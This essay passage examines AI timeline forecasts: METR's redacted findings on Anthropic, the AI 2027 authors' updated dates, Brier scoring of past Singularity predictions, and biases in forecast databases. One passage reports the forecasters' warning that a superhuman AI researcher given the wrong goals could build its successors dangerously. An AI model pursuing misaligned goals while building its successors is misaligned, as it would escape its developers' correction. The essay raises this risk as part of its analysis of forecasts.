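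In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared test-based forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from tests were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at Kokotajlo's April rate of four months per doubling, AI's performance in real work would lag its performance on tests by about 20 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than the forecasts implied, which would increase the lag.

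Naam's comparison is good evidence that a test horizon doesn't measure how long a job AI can do unsupervised in an office. It is weaker evidence about whether research is speeding up, because the new forecasts also used measures of progress and uplift, and METR based its estimate on the change in Anthropic's scores rather than their level. But if test scores have become a worse guide to real work, METR's main measure has the same problem. Anthropic's systems were also nearing the top scores on many of the tests.

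The redactions make these questions harder to settle. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic also removed the specific evidence that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

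Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the analysis behind this finding, which matters most to anyone extending the trend into 2027. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not all support the public conclusion.

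Bot Mutiny lists other limits on the investigation. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. These limits don't show that the estimate is wrong, but anyone who revises a forecast by years because of it is relying partly on trust in one small team.

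### Forecasts as software and as a call to act

By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's website stored each author's dated probability curves and let readers enter their own inputs. The group also explained changes to its forecasts in posts, which it planned to write about once a quarter. Readers could now see the median, the early and late ends of the range, and the assumptions, all of which had been hard to find when *AI 2027* came out.

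Frequent updates also leave less time for checking. Lifland and colleagues said they had hurried because the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their title said it looked as if the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", a stronger claim than the 35–65% probability they gave for TED-AI by the end of that year. According to 新智元, Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

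The authors used the forecast to call for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies were not on track to give a SAR the right goals, and that using one with the wrong goals to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also thought China would probably be able to steal the method for training a SAR.

Their dates are forecasts of what will happen if this call fails. A reader who accepts a 70% chance of a SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a pause that would prevent it, would put the overall probability at 49%. If companies do pause early in 2027, the outcome that year won't show whether the forecast was right.

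## How the forecasts that have come due turned out

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Since even they thought it was still to come, every forecast of a Singularity by an earlier date has missed. The table counts a forecast as missed if its author thought an event was more likely than not to happen by a certain date and it didn't.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result so far |
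|---|---|---|
| Good (1962): machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good (1965): ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Clemmensen (1996): Singularity | 2006 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky (2000): 95% chance of nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky (2002): Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | 2020 | Missed |
| Kokotajlo (2022 to January 2025): AGI, median | 2027 | Open |
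| Kurzweil (2005): human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge (1993): Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom (2008): under 50% for superintelligence | 2033 | Open, but hard to score |
| Karnofsky (2016): at least 10% for transformative AI | 2036 | Open, but hard to score |
| Aschenbrenner (2024): automated AI researcher "strikingly plausible" | 2027 | Too vague |
| MIRI (2017): "moderately higher probability" of AGI | 2035 | Too vague |

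The table leaves out Yudkowsky's 2005 and 2010, which were targets. Bostrom and Karnofsky gave only limits, which don't yield an exact score.

### Scoring the 2001 curve

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

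On the Brier scale, a perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If Yudkowsky's curve of October 2001 meant a 95% chance of a Singularity by 2020, it scores 0.95², or 0.90. A looser reading of the curve gives 72% by 2020, which scores 0.52. Someone who had said 20% would score 0.04. Yudkowsky's conditions were met, since there was no nuclear war and his institute was still at work in 2020, so the forecast counts as a miss.

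The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the score they should expect is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. Someone who truly believed 95% would have expected a score of about 0.05. The miss also favours the more cautious forecaster by 80% to 5%, or 16 to 1, for anyone who had trusted the two equally.

That is strong evidence about who was right on this question, but weak evidence about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 95% of the things they call 95% likely happen, so even a perfectly calibrated one misses one in twenty of these on average. Over twenty independent forecasts at 95%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 36% chance of no misses, a 38% chance of exactly one, and about a 7.5% chance of three or more. Nobody can tell the long-run rate from a single forecast. The cautious forecaster's 0.04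 is even weaker evidence, since someone who answered "20%" to every question would have received the same score.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast also scores 0.90, but it isn't a fully separate miss, because he made both forecasts within two years of each other and the same optimism about technology could explain both. Even dozens of questions may not be enough to show whether forecasters expect progress to be faster than it is. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis of 111 AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 69 of which had clear answers by then. An earlier analysis of 64 such questions had found only weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

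Critics can also choose their examples after seeing the results. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* critically reviews Yudkowsky's record, of which its author had formed a lower opinion after reading old mailing lists. The post did not explain how its examples were chosen, and the author later acknowledged that readers needed to know this. A fair test would use a list of forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes, including both Yudkowsky's lost bet on AlphaGo and his win on the Mathematical Olympiad.

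### Years remaining

The next table uses the forecasts of three people who gave dates repeatedly to test the old joke that the Singularity is always the same number of years away. It treats a bare year as the middle of that year and a range as its midpoint, and rounds to whole years.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Stated year | Kind of date | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Nov 1996 | Singularity | 2025 | Calculation | 29 |
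| Yudkowsky, Mar 1999 | Seed AI surpasses humans | 2020 | "Most realistic estimate" | 21 |
| Yudkowsky, Jan 2000 | Singularity | 2010 | Target | 10 |
| Yudkowsky, Jan 2001 | Singularity | 2008–2025 | Range | 16 |
| Yudkowsky, Oct 2001 | Singularity | 2008–2010 | Mode | 8 |
| Yudkowsky, Jan 2002 | Singularity | 2008–2015 | Likelier part of a range | 10 |
| Yudkowsky, Apr 2013 | Intelligence explosion | 2035 | Median | 22 |
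| Yudkowsky, Dec 2021 | AGI | "Well before 2050" | Implied median | Under 28 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | 2033 | End of a period | 35 |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Under 50% | 25 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | About 2050 | Sizeable chance, no figure | 36 |
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | AGI | 2070 | Inferred median | 52 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020 | AGI | 2050 | Inferred median | 30 |
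| Kokotajlo, Nov 2020 | Point of no return | 2030 | Median | 10 |
| Kokotajlo, Aug 2021 | AGI | 2029 | Median | 8 |
| Kokotajlo, Dec 2022 | AGI | 2027 | Median | 5 |
| Kokotajlo, Jan 2025 | AGI | 2027 | Median | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, Apr 2025 | AGI | 2027 / 2028 | Mode / median | 2 / 3 |
| Kokotajlo, Aug 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | Median | 4 |
| Kokotajlo, Dec 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Median | 4 |
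| Kokotajlo, Jan 2026 | AGI | Dec 2030 | Median | 5 |
| Kokotajlo, Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Median | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Nov 2027 | Median | 1 |
| Kokotajlo, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | "Likely" | About 1 |

The wait until the predicted date didn't stay constant for any of the forecasters. Yudkowsky's date came about 16 years closer between 1996 and October 2001, as he stopped calculating it from computer speed and based it on a plan for his own institute. It moved about 23 years further away between the range he gave in January 2002 and his 2013 median. Bostrom kept 2033 for superintelligence, so his wait shortened only because time passed. His 2014 statement is about a different event and gives no probability, so it doesn't show a delay.

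Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. His date for AGI moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, then about three and a half years later during 2025. In 2026 he mostly gave dates for an Automated Coder, which should arrive before AGI. His date for that milestone moved about two years earlier between December 2025 and August 2026, in forecasts that assumed companies would go as fast as they could. Comparing his January AGI date with his August Automated Coder date would wrongly suggest a shift of three years.

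I. J. Good's central forecast date moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century. That gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989, centred on 1979. In 1962 Good named 1978, and in 1970 he named about 1994, give or take ten years.

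### Ninety-five timelines

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Only 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year by the following rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
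- For a survey of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a prediction of only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

By these rules, Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a year he never singled out.

The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. The predicted date was most often 16 to 25 years ahead, as in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. This didn't surprise Armstrong and Sotala, because experts tend to judge well only when they get quick feedback. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose length people can estimate fairly well, from insight, whose timing people can't estimate well. Many people who based their forecasts on computer speed assumed without argument that AI needed only grind.

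The clustering of forecasts around twenty years ahead doesn't prove that those made in 2012 were wrong. A repeated prediction of human-level AI in "about twenty years" will eventually be right if such AI ever arrives, even if it was wrong every time before. In 2012 that prediction pointed to 2028–2037, which many forecasters in 2026 would consider reasonable.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* tested more directly whether the predicted wait for AI stays constant, using an edited version of the data. It found a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI. If successive forecasters had kept predicting the same calendar year, the wait would have shrunk steadily and the correlation would be strongly negative. The joke that AI is always the same number of years away is therefore roughly true of forecasters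 as a group, even though individuals moved their dates a great deal. But most of the predictions were made within a decade or two, and all six from before 1980 gave a wait below the overall median of 30 years.

The predicted wait has shrunk in more recent surveys. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, assuming that science continued undisrupted. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years away. In the 2022 survey it had been a 50% chance by 2060, 38 years away.

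The database also allowed a test of the idea behind Kevin Kelly's list, that people expect the event within their own lifetimes. In Pattie Maes's stronger version, they expect the technology to arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's date of death for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of that date, compared with the roughly 17% expected if predictions were spread evenly over the surrounding sixty years. A separate count by Sotala also found little support for Kelly's weaker version. Assuming a lifespan of about eighty years, 19 of 46 people had first predicted AI within their lifetimes and 27 after them. If people placed AI just before their own deaths, older forecasters would give much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is almost zero (−0.017).

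### Objections to the coding

The comparison between experts and others was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the "expert" column actually recorded how each person had made the prediction. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. The journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of forecaster.

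| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the data are sparse. This shows that the original finding gave no good reason to think experts and amateurs forecast alike, but not that any of the groups has useful knowledge of the date.

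AI Impacts also used a different rule for converting statements to years, recording the first year in which a person implied that AI was more likely than not. Armstrong's rules can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same. The AI Impacts rule also has a weakness, because it records someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as expecting it in 3000. Its staff also removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added a few predictions they knew of, which left 65. The median year moved only from 2030 to 2037.

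### Was early AI as over-hyped as people say?

Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found that AI researchers partly deserve their reputation for always promising too much, which leads many people to discount new forecasts. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but some of the most quoted examples exaggerate it. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he listed jobs in which people would keep an economic advantage. In 1970 Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky in Life magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Darrach's article was careless, even giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

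A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of opinion at the time. 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly expected it to take more than 50 years. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. The database contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

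Muehlhauser also thought that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been largely right in 1965 about the limits of the AI methods of the day. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) agreed in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that Dreyfus had done well. They added that the founders of the field had not been more reliable than this outside critic, though by any reasonable standard of the time they should have been.

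### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. They came from AI experts, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), and Todd. Several of the questions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel Todd joined in August 2025.

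| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
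| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd predicted faster progress than most on the two tests in the table, but actual progress was much faster still.

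Almost everyone underestimated how soon AI would solve a major problem in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. If the solution is correct, that forecast was far too low and scores 0.86, nearly as bad as the 2001 curve, which was too high.

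These misses aren't independent either. A system that reasons better does better on tests of mathematics and programming, and its maker can sell more of it. Todd explains that nobody could be sure in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last. A forecaster who expected it to end would have underestimated progress on most of the list.

The results also depend on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions and lists one success in five settled cases, the Olympiad gold medal. Its misses include forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of that year. A leading model had reached 37.2% by then. Todd's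 panel and the celebrities in the ledger made different mistakes, so both tallies can be right.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their story. By July 2026 their estimate was about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they had expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best result was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

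They got 65% by averaging within categories first, while a plain average over all the predictions gives 75%. They also graded their own predictions, which is risky even for a good forecaster. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions from the late 1990s, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

### What benchmarks and revenue can confirm

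An intelligence explosion requires capable AI, and it also requires AI to improve AI fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Test scores and revenue are mostly evidence about the first requirement, because someone who expects AI to become extremely useful and then level off would also predict that both would rise.

Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion by 2030 a 20% chance. If a year of strong benchmark results had a 60% chance of happening in a world heading for an explosion and a 40% chance in any other world, seeing them raises the reader's probability only to 27%. A finding that AI is greatly speeding up AI research would raise it from 20% to 60%, if that finding had a 60% chance in the first world and a 10% chance in the second. METR's findings at Anthropic, if correct, therefore matter more to a forecast of an explosion than a record score on another mathematics test.

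Revenue is less direct evidence on the question, because it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The two companies' sales of $100 billion a year were less than a thousandth of world output. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026. Their being right doesn't count against an intelligence explosion, since Yudkowsky had long argued that one could begin before the economy changed much.

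### Who becomes an advocate

People who expect AI soon have more reason to warn about it, so advocates' dates would be early even if nobody's judgement were at fault. In a group of 100 equally knowledgeable people, suppose 20 expect AI in each of 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070. If 50%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of these subgroups, respectively, become advocates, there will be 22 advocates. The median date will be 2050 for the whole group but 2040 for the advocates, and journalists who quote the most striking forecast will report 2030.

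The real effect is hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians for public statements since 2000, with the numbers of people from a related page:

| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers expect AI roughly two decades sooner than other AI researchers do. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, AI Impacts treats that gap as about the most that selection could explain. AGI researchers might also know more, or underestimate how long their own projects will take, and AI Impacts says all three explanations fit the data about equally well. Public statements predict AI roughly a decade sooner than surveys of similar people, which suggests a smaller selection effect, though individual surveys ranged from two years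 earlier than the statements to 23 years later.

The database itself was selective. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Contractors working with MIRI had compiled the original database, and he suspected that people with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

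A broader group isn't automatically more accurate. The survey by Stein-Perlman and colleagues reached thousands of researchers, and most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates, so selection bias should affect it much less. Yet over the 18 months Todd covered, the less selected groups underestimated the pace of progress, while *AI 2027* overestimated it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that AI company leaders have been too optimistic but also among the most accurate about recent progress.

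People also select forecasters after the results are in. If 64 people answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, two of them on average would get all five right, and they would look like the ones to listen to next time. Choosing the forecasters beforehand and continuing to ask them helps prevent this. LEAP has started to do so with its panel, which first answered a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and answered it again for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
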